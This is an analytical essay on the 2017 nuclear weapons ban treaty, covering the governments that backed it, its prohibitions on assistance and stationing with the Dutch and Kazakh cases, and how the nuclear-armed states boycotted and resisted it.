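Norway's main contribution was money. It paid for much of the early research, helped ICAN open its Geneva office and made the campaign its official partner for the Oslo conference. Jonas Gahr Støre, the foreign minister when the plans took shape, mainly hoped that progress on disarmament would restore faith in the NPT. He did not necessarily want a ban, though others involved had wanted one from the start. After a new coalition took office in Oslo in autumn 2013, Norway gradually withdrew and adopted NATO's position, apparently so that Washington would see it as a good ally. The movement had lost its first sponsor, but by then Mexico and Austria were ready to take over.

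Austria issued the pledge, and its disarmament ambassador, Alexander Kmentt, was one of the initiative's chief architects. In slides about the Vienna conference, Kmentt said the aim was to make people see nuclear weapons as a "dangerous liability" and not as essential to security. Mexico was willing to force a choice where other hosts might have looked for common ground.

South Africa had built nuclear weapons and given them up. It had proposed the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995, so it could speak as a disappointed party to the bargain. In 2015 it told the review conference that the nuclear powers' conduct made "nonsense" of that proposal and described the nuclear order as "nuclear apartheid". Brazil told the same conference that states had a sovereign right to leave the NPT, and that the best incentive to stay was for the nuclear powers to disarm. Ireland had argued for using stigma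 since 2013. Costa Rica had pressed for a treaty since the 1990s and later chaired the negotiations.

These governments did not all have outstanding humanitarian records. Egypt, a vocal supporter, had joined neither the landmine treaty nor the Chemical Weapons Convention, while Canada, Germany and Norway, which had championed earlier humanitarian causes, came to oppose the nuclear ban. Egeland concludes that the supporters shared an inferior position under the NPT and a belief that the nuclear powers had broken their side of the deal. This suggests that pictures of victims would have persuaded far fewer governments without this grievance.

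Ritchie and Egeland call the campaign a "diplomacy of resistance", in which weaker parties challenge an established order largely from inside official diplomacy. They sort power into the four kinds described by the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall. Compulsory power is direct control, for example through military threats. Institutional power works through rules, such as the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. Structural power comes from position, such as a permanent seat on the Security Council. Productive power shapes what people take for granted, for example that nuclear weapons have kept the peace.

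The movement began with productive power because testimony and argument were available to it. By taking the ban to the UN, it turned a change in how diplomats talked into institutional power. It hoped the treaty would also give it some compulsory power, limited to moral censure. Ritchie and Egeland acknowledge that the movement had no structural power and could not change nuclear policy directly. They expected the first result to be continued division within the NPT.

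Egeland was close to the events he describes. From 2013 to 2016 he worked at the International Law and Policy Institute in Oslo, which received Norwegian funding for its research on the humanitarian approach. That may explain his sympathy for the approach, though he is frank about its supporters' mixed motives.

### Could the momentum have gone elsewhere?

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *The nuclear weapons ban treaty*, argue that the movement wasted a good start. The early conferences had drawn attention to accidents, contaminated land and neglected victims, problems no government wants. The United States was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on cleaning up after its weapons programme, and the eventual bill could reach $347 billion, more than the weapons cost to make. Safety and environmental protection were far worse in most other nuclear-armed states. Sagan and Valentino think that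 every state, nuclear-armed or not, should have been able to cooperate on these problems, and that the push for a ban replaced this work with a dispute.

They add that campaigners could have pressed other governments to copy American guidance that forbids deliberate nuclear attacks on civilians. A movement that rejects any possession of nuclear weapons can hardly discuss how to target them lawfully.

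Pretorius (2017), defending the ban before the treaty existed, grants that arms control is useful but argues that it cannot go far enough because it accepts deterrence. A deterrent works only if enemies believe that its owner might use it, so governments that rely on one will always resist controlling it too tightly. Her extreme example is Richard Nixon's "madman theory", the idea of frightening opponents by seeming unstable enough to launch. ICAN points out that the treaty obliges its members to help victims and clean up contaminated land. Sagan and Valentino reply that this puts no pressure on the nuclear powers, which have not joined.

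The history of the conferences counts against part of Sagan and Valentino's case. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted Oslo even though the agenda consisted of the subjects Sagan and Valentino wanted everyone to discuss, and no government had yet proposed a text for a ban. Practical work also continued. In March 2015 the United States launched an international partnership to develop ways of verifying disarmament. Egeland suggests it may have done so to appease frustrated states without nuclear weapons. If so, pressure for a ban helped produce a practical measure.

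Their doubts about stigma are harder to answer. Studies of tax evasion, energy use and other behavior find that people tend to follow a norm when they expect others in their own group to follow it, and no nuclear-armed state could expect that of the other eight. The ban's supporters were counting instead on the citizens of the democratic nuclear states and of their allies.

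## What the 2017 treaty forbids and how it presses on outsiders

The full General Assembly confirmed the committee's decision in December 2016, and on 27 March 2017 delegates from 132 states met in New York to write the treaty. Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, chaired the conference. The delegates debated for a week, and on 22 May she presented a first draft. They returned on 15 June, worked through two more drafts and voted on 7 July. They needed only about four weeks of meetings because no nuclear-armed state took part and they left most of the technical work of disarmament for later.

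The last dispute was over how a member could leave. Most delegations disliked a clause that let a state withdraw by citing its "supreme interests", because they held that no security interest could justify mass destruction, but a minority insisted on it. Under the compromise, a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, the treaty still binds it until the war ends.

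In the final vote, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The Netherlands was the only NATO member at the talks, and the United States keeps nuclear bombs at a Dutch air base. Casey-Maslen (2018) reports in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* that the Dutch government called the text "incompatible" with its NATO obligations. Three weeks before the vote, both governments had raised doubts about the clause that forbids members to help others with nuclear weapons. The Dutch wanted its verbs defined, and Singapore complained that the clause was "not clear".

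### The seven prohibitions

Article 1 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* contains seven prohibitions, as absolute as those on landmines and cluster munitions.

| Clause | What a party may not do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons |
| (b) | Transfer them, or control over them, to anyone |
| (c) | Receive them, or control over them, from anyone |
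| (d) | Use them or threaten to use them |
| (e) | Assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids |
| (f) | Seek or receive help in doing what the treaty forbids |
| (g) | Allow anyone to station, install or deploy nuclear weapons on its territory |

Clauses (a) to (c) required little new of most members, which had already promised under the NPT not to acquire the weapons. Clause (d) goes further by banning threats, on which deterrence depends. Indonesia proposed adding threats to the draft in June, with support from Iran and others. The parties later made the connection explicit in the declaration printed in the United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties to the Treaty* (2022), where they called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" that relies on the threat of actual use.

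But a state without nuclear weapons cannot threaten anyone with them, so members also give up little under clause (d). Clauses (e), (f) and (g) matter more for states outside the treaty, because nuclear-armed states do not maintain their arsenals entirely alone. They may need fissile material, software or missile technology from other countries, as Casey-Maslen points out, and bases for their bombers close to a possible war. The treaty cannot bind the United States or Russia, but it can forbid its own members to provide these things. Each time a supplier or host joined, a nuclear power would lose a partner and have to find another, do the work itself or go without.

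### Assistance and encouragement

The verbs in clause (e) come from the NPT. The five recognised nuclear powers promised in its first article not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The ban treaty also uses these verbs to bar its members from helping the five keep their weapons.

Later disarmament treaties widened the rule. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbade help to states and international organisations, and the Chemical Weapons Convention extended this to companies and individuals. Negotiators of the cluster munitions convention then narrowed the rule by leaving out the words "in any way", because several NATO members wanted to keep planning operations with the United States. The ban treaty includes those words, so it also forbids indirect help.

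Under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers only for assistance it gives knowingly, so not every contribution breaches the treaty. Casey-Maslen, who worked for ICAN when he wrote, concludes that a party may not sell missile technology it knows is meant for nuclear weapons, or gather intelligence for choosing nuclear targets. The limit on intelligence matters for New Zealand, the only member of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance that has joined the treaty. It can help its American and British partners detect a secret weapons programme, but it cannot help them pick sites in North Korea for a nuclear strike.

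Encouragement covers any attempt, successful or not, to persuade someone to do something or keep doing it. A government can therefore break the rule with words alone, for example by endorsing an alliance document that calls for nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) is the fullest attempt to apply the clause. This yearly survey, which began as a project of Norwegian People's Aid and ICAN, compares the conduct of every state, including those that have not joined, with the treaty's requirements. Its legal interpretations are the campaign's and have no official standing, but they show how many kinds of help the clause could cover. The table gives its findings for umbrella states in 2025.

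| Kind of help | Umbrella states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear planning | 33 | Membership of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group |
| Aircraft and other military capabilities | 15 | Belgian jets certified to carry American bombs |
| Strike exercises and shows of force | At least 13 | NATO's yearly Steadfast Noon exercise |
| Logistics and technical support | 6 | Security at the bases that store the bombs |
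| Key components | 5 | Work on French missiles by joint ventures of Airbus |
| State ownership of the makers | 4 | Germany's 10.8 per cent of Airbus |

The figure for planning seems too high because it includes Australia, which, according to the survey, has no formal consultations with Washington on nuclear planning.

France presents its nuclear force as a symbol of national independence, yet ArianeGroup, the company that maintains its submarine-launched missiles, is half owned by an Airbus division headquartered in Germany. Airbus itself is headquartered in the Netherlands and has an office in Spain. In its entries on components, the Monitor holds all three governments responsible. If one of them joined the treaty, it would have to deal with a company on its own soil, and Article 5 requires members to use criminal penalties where appropriate.

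Clause (f) forbids parties to seek or receive help with any banned activity. In March 2025 Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, repeated his call for the United States to base nuclear weapons in his country. None came, but a party to the treaty would have broken the clause just by asking.

### Transit, money and joint exercises

The delegates left several disputes unsettled, including whether to ban transit, meaning the passage of nuclear weapons through a country's waters, ports or airspace. Nigeria and the Caribbean states asked for a ban during the negotiations, as did PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament. In *The ban treaty, transit and national implementation*, PNND imagined a nuclear-armed submarine visiting a member's port a few months after the treaty's adoption and asked whether that would "make a mockery of the treaty". Most regional nuclear-weapon-free zones let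 each member decide whether to allow such visits.

The final text does not mention transit, so whether the treaty forbids it depends on what "deployment" means in clause (g). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor suggests that in normal times a stay would probably have to last at least 72 hours to count as deployment, with a shorter minimum during a crisis. The treaty sets no minimum, so a government that wanted to admit a nuclear-armed ship for a week could argue for a longer one.

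The dispute over financing was about banks. Don't Bank on the Bomb, which tracks investment in the makers of nuclear weapons, has collected the delegates' statements. Cuba, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines and others wanted the treaty to forbid financing explicitly, and Peru wanted the ban to cover financial services for companies that make key components. Austria agreed that a government loan for another country's nuclear weapons would be assistance, but it opposed a separate ban on financing because it worried that this would raise the question of "activities of banks in our country", such as loans to a company that also makes some nuclear parts. Mexico, South Africa and Sweden also thought the existing wording was enough.

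The word "financing" does not appear in the treaty, so members can disagree about how much of it they have banned. Cuba declared on joining that clause (e) prohibits the financing of any forbidden activity. The Ban Monitor takes a middle position. It considers it legal to buy ordinary shares in a company that makes nuclear weapons, but not to buy a stake large enough to influence the company or to make a loan earmarked for nuclear weapons work. Even this narrower reading would apply to private banks and individuals as well as governments.

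The text does not mention joint exercises either. Casey-Maslen argues that members may train with nuclear-armed allies as long as the training does not help or encourage those allies to keep or use nuclear weapons. His example is Aurora 17, an exercise Sweden held in 2017 with American and other NATO forces. Steadfast Noon would be forbidden, because it rehearses a nuclear strike. Exercises with bombers are harder to classify, since the same aircraft can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. In March 2025 Norwegian fighters escorted an American B-52 at low altitude over Oslo. The Monitor could not establish whether such flights demonstrated nuclear or conventional power, so it counted none of them as a conflict with the treaty.

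### What the Netherlands would have to change

The Netherlands is a good test of how much these clauses demand, since it voted against the treaty and is a host state. The United States is thought to keep 10 to 15 B61 bombs in underground vaults at Volkel air base. The bombs stay in American custody, but in a war, once Washington authorised their release, Dutch pilots would fly them to their targets in F-35s.

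This arrangement has survived under the NPT, which forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons to states like the Netherlands. *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited in Light of the NPT* (Hayashi, 2021) explains that the arrangement was first defended on the understanding that stationing the bombs abroad transferred neither ownership nor control. That argument fails under clause (g) of the 2017 treaty, which forbids stationing regardless of who controls the weapons. The Netherlands could not join with an exception for Volkel, because Article 16 rules out reservations.

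The treaty would take effect for the Netherlands 90 days after the Dutch government deposited its ratification. Within another 30 days, the government would have to declare to the UN whether another state's nuclear weapons were on its territory. The UN publishes these declarations on its website. Making one would by itself break with NATO's policy of neither confirming nor denying where the weapons are.

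Article 4 then requires a host state to ensure that the weapons are removed promptly, by a deadline that the members were to set at their first meeting. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Setting the deadline for nuclear weapon destruction under the TPNW* suggested up to three years. Kütt (2022) gave the members evidence for a much shorter limit. He studied American and Soviet withdrawals from Cuba, East Germany, Taiwan, Hungary, South Korea and Greece, and found that each took less than 90 days once the decision was made. The bombs in Europe travel back to the United States for maintenance, so the aircraft, trained crews and safety rules for removing them already exist.

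The members gave states that host another country's nuclear weapons a maximum of 90 days to have them removed. Nuclear-armed states that join get ten years to destroy their weapons, with a possible extension of up to five, according to the United Nations report and the Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. If the 90 days run from the date the treaty takes effect for a new member, the Dutch government would have about six months after ratifying to have the last bomb removed.

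To comply with the treaty, the Netherlands would have to do more than remove the bombs from Volkel. Its air force would have to give up its nuclear role, stop preparing F-35s and pilots for it, and stay out of the Steadfast Noon nuclear exercise, which was based in the Netherlands in 2025. Dutch officials could no longer help plan nuclear strikes, and the government would have to address the Airbus ventures. Article 18 protects a member's existing agreements only if they are consistent with the treaty, so it would not protect the secret agreements thought to govern the bombs. Article 12 would also oblige the Dutch to encourage all other states to join, including the United States and the countries still hosting American bombs.

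Legally, at least, the Netherlands could join the treaty and stay in NATO. The North Atlantic Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and France belongs to the alliance without sitting in its Nuclear Planning Group. Members have also added footnotes to alliance documents when they disagreed with a passage. The Monitor has drafted a footnote for members that join the ban treaty, in which a state would declare that it "does not support the possession or use of nuclear weapons" on its behalf.

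Before the negotiations, the United States warned its NATO allies that an ally that joined the treaty might feel legally required to block all nuclear cooperation in NATO. Casey-Maslen disagrees, because a promise not to assist something does not create a duty to prevent it. If the Netherlands joined, it would have to stay out of nuclear sharing but could let Belgium and Germany continue.

The Netherlands would be in a far less comfortable position politically than legally. At their 2024 summit NATO's leaders called nuclear deterrence the "cornerstone" of the alliance's security, so a Dutch footnote rejecting that statement would be more serious than a routine reservation about wording. Militarily, NATO would lose one of the six bases where the United States is believed to store bombs in Europe, and a small share of a stock of roughly 100 to 120. The United States could also move the bombs,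 and other allies might fill the gap. Poland has volunteered to host, and Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35s able to carry nuclear bombs. A Dutch exit would matter most if Belgian and German voters then asked why their own governments had stayed.

### Kazakhstan and Russian missile tests

No host state has joined, so Kazakhstan is the hardest case among the treaty's members. It has unusual moral authority because it gave up the nuclear weapons left on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed and, by its own count, suffered 456 Soviet nuclear tests. It is also a military ally of Russia and leases Russia the Sary-Shagan range, which the Soviet government set up in 1956.

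Some critics said from the start that these ties made Kazakhstan's membership hollow. The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2019) describes charges that Kazakhstan relied on Russia's nuclear deterrent through the Collective Security Treaty Organization and that it let Russia test missile defences on its soil. The first charge is hard to prove. The Russian defence minister said in 2024 that Russia's nuclear doctrine covered the alliance's members, but the alliance has never adopted an official document to that effect. A 2006 treaty also commits Kazakhstan not to assist or encourage the possession of nuclear weapons.

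The second became more serious on 11 April 2023, when Russia fired an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with a training warhead from its own territory into Sary-Shagan. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russian ICBM Test Raises Questions for Kazakhstan*, reports that the Russian defence ministry said the launch had confirmed technical solutions for new strategic missiles. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, thought that tests of radars and interceptors could be justified under the treaty because those systems are defensive, but that ICBMs exist to deliver nuclear weapons.

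Kazakhstan said it was in full compliance because nobody had placed, tested or used a nuclear weapon, or an "indivisible" part of one, on its territory. This is a serious legal argument, and other members have also distinguished a warhead from its missile. Ireland's *Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons Act 2019*, which applies the treaty there, excludes a means of delivery from its definition of a nuclear weapon if the two can be separated.

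But the argument answers clause (g) better than clause (e), because a missile test can help a state develop its nuclear forces even if no warhead is present. Kazakhstan would also struggle to claim it didn't know about the tests, since under the lease the two governments agree on the testing schedule each year. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor therefore found the practice inconsistent with the ban on assistance, and after another test in April 2024 it rated Kazakhstan non-compliant. Its country profile, *Kazakhstan*, recommends that the government ask Russia to stop testing nuclear-capable missiles there.

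That verdict had no legal effect. The treaty has no court or inspectorate to decide such cases. Under Article 11, members in a dispute are to negotiate, and the meeting of all members may offer to help. Kazakhstan later presided over the third such meeting, in March 2025. Russia appears to have fired no ICBM into Sary-Shagan that year, and the Monitor again rated Kazakhstan fully compliant. There is no evidence that the treaty caused the pause. Russia had been building its own test base in Siberia, which could make the Kazakh range unnecessary regardless of why Russia was building it.

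### A signal to states that have not joined

Stigmatizing nuclear weapons remained the treaty's purpose. Fiji asked for this in the first week of the talks, and in 2022 the parties adopted the aim of "further stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons".

The legal theory behind this is close to Bower's argument about landmines, that a treaty makes even states outside it explain themselves. Once the "legal gap" was filled, a government could no longer answer that no such treaty existed and had to say why it would not sign. Under clause (e), legislators can ask more specific questions about people far from any launch site. A Dutch legislator can ask about the pilots at Volkel, and a German one about the state's shares in Airbus, without having to persuade Washington first.

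The parties also hope to build a "peremptory norm", a rule like the prohibition of genocide that binds every state and that no treaty can override. That goal is very distant, because such a rule needs acceptance by the international community as a whole, and nine nuclear-armed states and 33 umbrella states currently reject this one.

One objection to the treaty is that it changes nothing because it binds only states that already comply. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor rated all 99 parties and signatories as compliant in 2025, but this doesn't show that the treaty changed their behavior, since most of them had nothing to give up. Their compliance also doesn't by itself reduce the arsenals of states outside the treaty.

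Kazakhstan is a partial exception, since the clause did create a conflict between its treaty obligations and its arrangements with Russia. The Marshall Islands, a long-standing critic of nuclear testing, has not joined the treaty. It leases land to the United States for a missile range at Kwajalein Atoll, where unarmed American ICBMs came down three times in 2025. By the Monitor's reading, those tests would have to stop if it joined. The clause would then restrict what the United States could do there, which also gives a small state with a powerful tenant a reason to stay out.

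Nuclear-armed states acted as if the treaty mattered. Casey-Maslen writes that they used considerable influence to keep other countries from joining because they expected the ban on assistance to hinder them. As a campaigner, he had a motive to think so, but the United States warned NATO in 2016 about the same effects, including damage to alliances and to the legitimacy of deterrence.

Because clause (e) is so broad, it makes clear to outsiders what members consider unacceptable, but it also requires the most of the states whose help the nuclear powers would miss. A narrower clause, like the one in the cluster munitions convention, might have been easier for some NATO members to accept, but it could also have let them keep planning nuclear strikes.

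## How the nuclear powers boycotted and resisted the treaty, 2016–2021

The United States began objecting to the ban before anyone had drafted the treaty. On 17 October 2016, ten days before the disarmament committee voted on L.41, the US mission to NATO sent the allies a paper that soon leaked. According to *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif, 2016), American diplomats used it to urge allies and partners to vote against negotiations and "not to merely abstain". ICAN's *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016) adds that the allies were to stay out of the talks if they began anyway.

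States had suggested provisions for a treaty in Geneva that summer. InDepthNews (2016) reported that the Americans counted at least nine that would have a "direct impact" on extended deterrence, the promise to defend allies with American nuclear weapons. Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) quotes an American warning that a treaty could affect states that never joined it, even before it entered into force. The Dutch peace organisation PAX replied in *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) that the list of provisions was a collection of everyone's suggestions, not a draft treaty.

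Over the next four years, the nuclear powers responded with boycotts, joint statements and letters. Sauer and Reveraert sort such reactions into five ways of managing a stigma. Only one of these, acceptance, would lead a government to give up its weapons.

### Avoidance

A state avoids a stigma by hiding what discredits it or by staying away from occasions where others might raise it. Sauer and Reveraert find examples of both. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, the European states that host nuclear bombs will not discuss them, and Japanese governments kept quiet about secret agreements that let American warships bring nuclear weapons into port.

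However, these silences began long before the ban treaty, for other reasons. Admitting that Israel was behind a suspected nuclear test in 1979 would have forced President Carter to impose sanctions on the country, according to an article by Avner Cohen quoted on Arms Control Law.

The boycott of the 2017 negotiations is better evidence of avoidance. Twenty-eight of NATO's 29 members took part in it, according to Chatham House's *NATO's concerns about the TPNW* (2021). But some governments stayed away very publicly. On 27 March 2017, as the delegates were about to begin, Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, stood with her British counterpart and a French envoy just outside the hall and spoke to reporters. She said there was nothing she wanted more for her family than a world without nuclear weapons, "but we have to be realistic", and that 40 countries were not taking part, International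 Business Times UK reported. Word had spread beforehand that there would be no questions, according to Lee (2017), in *Nikki Haley On Why USA Not Part of UN Nuclear Confab*.

Haley stayed out of the debate but called the press to publicize her refusal, so the United States was not only trying to escape attention. Japan went further and explained its refusal at the conference itself on the opening day.

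### Rejection

A state rejects a stigma when it understands the accusation but denies that it applies. Sauer and Reveraert take Austria in 2000 as their model case. Other European governments imposed symbolic sanctions on Austria because a far-right party had entered its government. Austrians replied that they had held a free election and so had kept to European principles, and they regarded the end of the sanctions as a victory.

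On 7 July 2017, the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". In October 2018 Russia and China joined them in the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government. In it, all five recognised nuclear powers refused to sign the ban treaty and denied that it set "any new standards or norms".

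Britain gave the clearest example of a nuclear power rejecting the treaty. The UK government's *UNGA 73 First Committee UK statement* described chemical and biological weapons as "repugnant to human conscience", but dismissed the nuclear ban for ignoring "the security context". Britain thus accepted that a treaty can properly stigmatize some weapons of mass destruction, but not the kind it owned. A year earlier it had called itself a "responsible Nuclear Weapons State", an idea ICAN attacked when it said there were no safe hands for nuclear weapons.

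The three Western powers also said in July 2017 that they would not accept any claim that the ban contributed to customary international law. Such law grows out of what states generally do and accept as law, and it can bind states that never signed a treaty. Rietiker, in *New Hope for Nuclear Disarmament or “Much Ado About Nothing?”*, reads the statement as an attempt to become "persistent objectors", states that escape a customary rule because they opposed it while it was forming. He thinks this has limited effect, because an objector cannot stop a rule from forming for everyone else and gets no exemption from a peremptory norm.

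### Counter-stigmatization

A target can also reverse a stigma by presenting the stigmatized attribute as a source of pride or a means to a higher purpose, as Cuba did with American hostility. The nuclear powers had done this for decades. In their July 2017 statement, the three Western powers called deterrence "essential to keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years", as quoted in JURIST's *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty* (2017). When the treaty opened for signature that September, NATO said the purpose of its nuclear capability was to "preserve peace, prevent coercion, and deter aggression".

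Some officials also tried to discredit the treaty's supporters. According to Rediff (2017), Haley warned that a ban would disarm those "of us who are good". Vladimir Yermakov of the Russian foreign ministry had called a hasty prohibition "catastrophic" and "treacherous". In the UK government's *Non-proliferation and international stability*, British diplomats complained of an "echoing silence on compliance issues" from some of the treaty's keenest promoters.

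Sauer and Reveraert warn that stigmatization can backfire, because a government that takes pride in its weapons may hold on to them more tightly when others condemn them.

### Evasion

A state evades a stigma by admitting to the stigmatized attribute and blaming someone else for it. India justifies its arsenal by pointing to China and Pakistan, and Pakistan points to India's stronger conventional forces. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, promised that his people would "eat grass and leaves" if necessary to match an Indian bomb. North Korea blames the United States. In its July 2017 *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons*, Britain blamed no particular country but said that an "unpredictable international security environment" required it to keep its deterrent.

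Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a good answer to this argument in *Nuclear-armed States Panic as Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty Becomes International Law* (2020). He points out that many states without nuclear weapons are in dangerous regions, some next to nuclear-armed neighbours. If danger justifies keeping the weapons, it would also justify acquiring them, which the NPT forbids these states to do.

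A government that blames its circumstances for keeping nuclear weapons, instead of taking pride in them, implies that it would disarm in better circumstances. In 2018 the five powers said they supported "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons". Campaigners can hold them to that, although a government can always cite a new danger as a reason to keep its weapons.

Sauer and Reveraert suggest sorting the nine states by how each manages stigma. This is difficult because governments used several responses at once. Within about a year, for example, Britain rejected the stigma, praised deterrence and blamed its circumstances.

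### Acceptance

None of the nine nuclear-armed states accepted the stigma between 2016 and 2021. Accepting it would have meant agreeing that they were falling short and changing their behaviour. Sauer and Reveraert's best precedent is South Africa. According to Archbishop Desmond Tutu, President F. W. de Klerk said that giving up the bomb was essential to turning "a pariah state" into an accepted member of the family of nations. But South Africa was a pariah mainly because of apartheid, and it disarmed to regain a standing that the United States and China have never lost.

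They thought Britain was the most likely to come under pressure. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the Labour Party, had said he would never "push the button", and the Scottish National Party also opposed nuclear weapons. Corbyn lost the 2019 election, and in March 2021 Boris Johnson's government raised the limit on Britain's stockpile to 260 warheads.

### Pressure on allies, partners and members

Washington had pressured its allies before 2016. In March 2015 Japan decided not to support Austria's pledge after the United States urged it not to, according to officials quoted in The Japan Times' *Because of U.S. nuclear umbrella, Japan not to support Austrian document* (2015). The Korea Times' *US pressuring S. Korea, other allies to vote against ban* (2016) reported that the United States lobbied South Korea, Japan and NATO before the vote on L.41. France wrote to French members of the European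 Parliament, asking them to oppose a resolution in favour of the talks. Nearly every American treaty ally voted against L.41.

The Netherlands abstained. PAX had collected 40,000 signatures, enough to force a parliamentary debate, and in April 2016 Dutch legislators debated for more than four hours and passed several motions in favour of a ban. This public pressure led the government to send delegates to the negotiations, but they voted against the treaty and the government did not sign it. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* reports that, besides citing NATO, the delegates objected that parts of the text were unverifiable and that it could undermine the NPT.

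Sweden had more freedom because it was then a NATO partner, not yet a member. It voted for L.41, took part in the talks and voted for the treaty, though it regretted the lack of an effective verification system. *Towards the Prohibition of Nuclear Arms?* (de Champchesnel, 2018) notes that the government was still examining the text and intended to let parliament decide on ratification.

Press reports are the main source for what the Americans did next. Swedish newspapers reported in 2017 that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had warned his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist, in a letter that signing the treaty could damage military cooperation between the two countries. In January 2019 an official inquiry led by the diplomat Lars-Erik Lundin advised against joining, and in July the government announced that it would not sign for the time being.

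The warning probably mattered, because Sweden was working more closely with NATO out of concern about Russia, but it can't be the whole explanation. Swedish diplomats had voiced doubts about verification before the reported letter. Switzerland, a neutral country that depended far less on American military help, also voted for the treaty, carried out its own review and decided not to sign.

In October 2020, when the treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, the United States wrote to states that had already joined and asked them to withdraw. "We believe that you have made a strategic error", said the letter, which the Associated Press obtained (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*, 2020). It described the five recognised nuclear powers and NATO as "unified" against the treaty's possible effects. But in talking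 points sent to the treaty's core supporters that month, quoted by Rauf, the United States accused Russia and China of a "headlong nuclear arms build-up" aimed at military dominance.

No state withdrew. Honduras deposited the fiftieth ratification on 24 October, and the treaty entered into force 90 days later.

### China's quieter line

The nine resisted in different ways.

| State | Humanitarian conferences, 2013–2014 | Vote on L.41, October 2016 | Joint statement, October 2018 |
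|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Vienna only | No | Joined |
| United Kingdom | Vienna only | No | Joined |
| France | None | No | Joined |
| Russia | None | No | Joined |
| China | Vienna, informally | Abstained | Joined |
| Israel | None | No | Not a party to it |
| India | Attended | Abstained | Not a party to it |
| Pakistan | Attended | Abstained | Not a party to it |
| North Korea | None | Yes | Not a party to it |

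North Korea gave up nothing by voting to negotiate a ban, and it then stayed away from the negotiations, according to UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2017). When Haley asked outside the hall whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban, she did not mention its vote five months earlier. India and Pakistan listened to the humanitarian case and abstained, but later rejected the treaty as well.

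China's abstention surprised observers because it broke with the other permanent members of the Security Council. China may have been indifferent, since no country hosts its nuclear weapons and the clauses on stationing and assistance therefore threatened it much less than the United States. But it also went to Vienna informally and joined the 2018 statement, which an indifferent government had no need to do.

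There is some evidence that China was sympathetic. In the same 2016 session, it voted for a resolution that called the use of nuclear weapons a "crime against humanity" and requested talks on a convention prohibiting their use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Controversial Nuclear Ban Talks to Begin*. The three Western powers voted against the resolution and Russia abstained. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so a ban on use suits its policy, though a ban on possession does not.

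Tactics explain more of China's conduct. In a 2015 working paper for the NPT's members, China called for an end to nuclear umbrellas and nuclear sharing and for the withdrawal of all nuclear weapons deployed abroad. Those demands fell mainly on the United States, as would much of the pressure from the ban treaty. By abstaining, China could stay on good terms with the treaty's many supporters in the developing world while the United States, France and Russia took the blame for opposing them. This is an inference from China's conduct, but it also fits China's decision in 2018 to sign a text denying that the treaty could create a norm.

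### The case against the treaty

The ban's opponents complained most often that it would harm the NPT. They objected partly to Article 18, which American officials read as letting the ban override the NPT. Rietiker agrees that the ban takes priority in a conflict, and reports that this troubled some delegations. But a conflict is hard to find. The NPT tolerates five nuclear arsenals and does not require any state to have one, so a state can obey both treaties by having none.

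The complaint about safeguards has more substance. Safeguards are the IAEA's inspections to check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. After inspectors missed secret programmes in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives them wider access. By 2018 it was in force in 129 states. De Champchesnel, a researcher at the French defence ministry's institute, criticises the ban treaty for not requiring the Protocol. The omission was a missed opportunity, but the Americans exaggerated when they said that the treaty "turns back the clock" on verification. Members must keep the safeguards they already have, and those with none must accept at least the basic kind.

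The political argument against the treaty is that it divided the NPT's members. The ban's supporters reply that the NPT itself requires disarmament negotiations and that the ban is one way to carry them out. Brazil's ambassador, Antonio de Aguiar Patriota, said that states without nuclear weapons were "doubling up" on their promise never to acquire them. Rietiker asks whether the boycott breached the nuclear powers' own duty to negotiate in good faith. The NPT's members had already failed to agree in 2005 and 2015, so the treaty deepened their division but did not start it.

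The resisters also said that the ban would weaken deterrence. Matthew Harries, an analyst writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2017, argued that it could reopen old quarrels inside NATO and make it harder for the alliance to stay united against Russian nuclear threats. Supporters do not deny that they want to weaken reliance on deterrence. Austria's ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, replied that if nuclear weapons really were indispensable to national security, more states would want them. Neither side disproved the other, because Harries was worried about a divided alliance facing Russia, while Hajnoczi was worried about a world with more nuclear powers and more chances for an accident.

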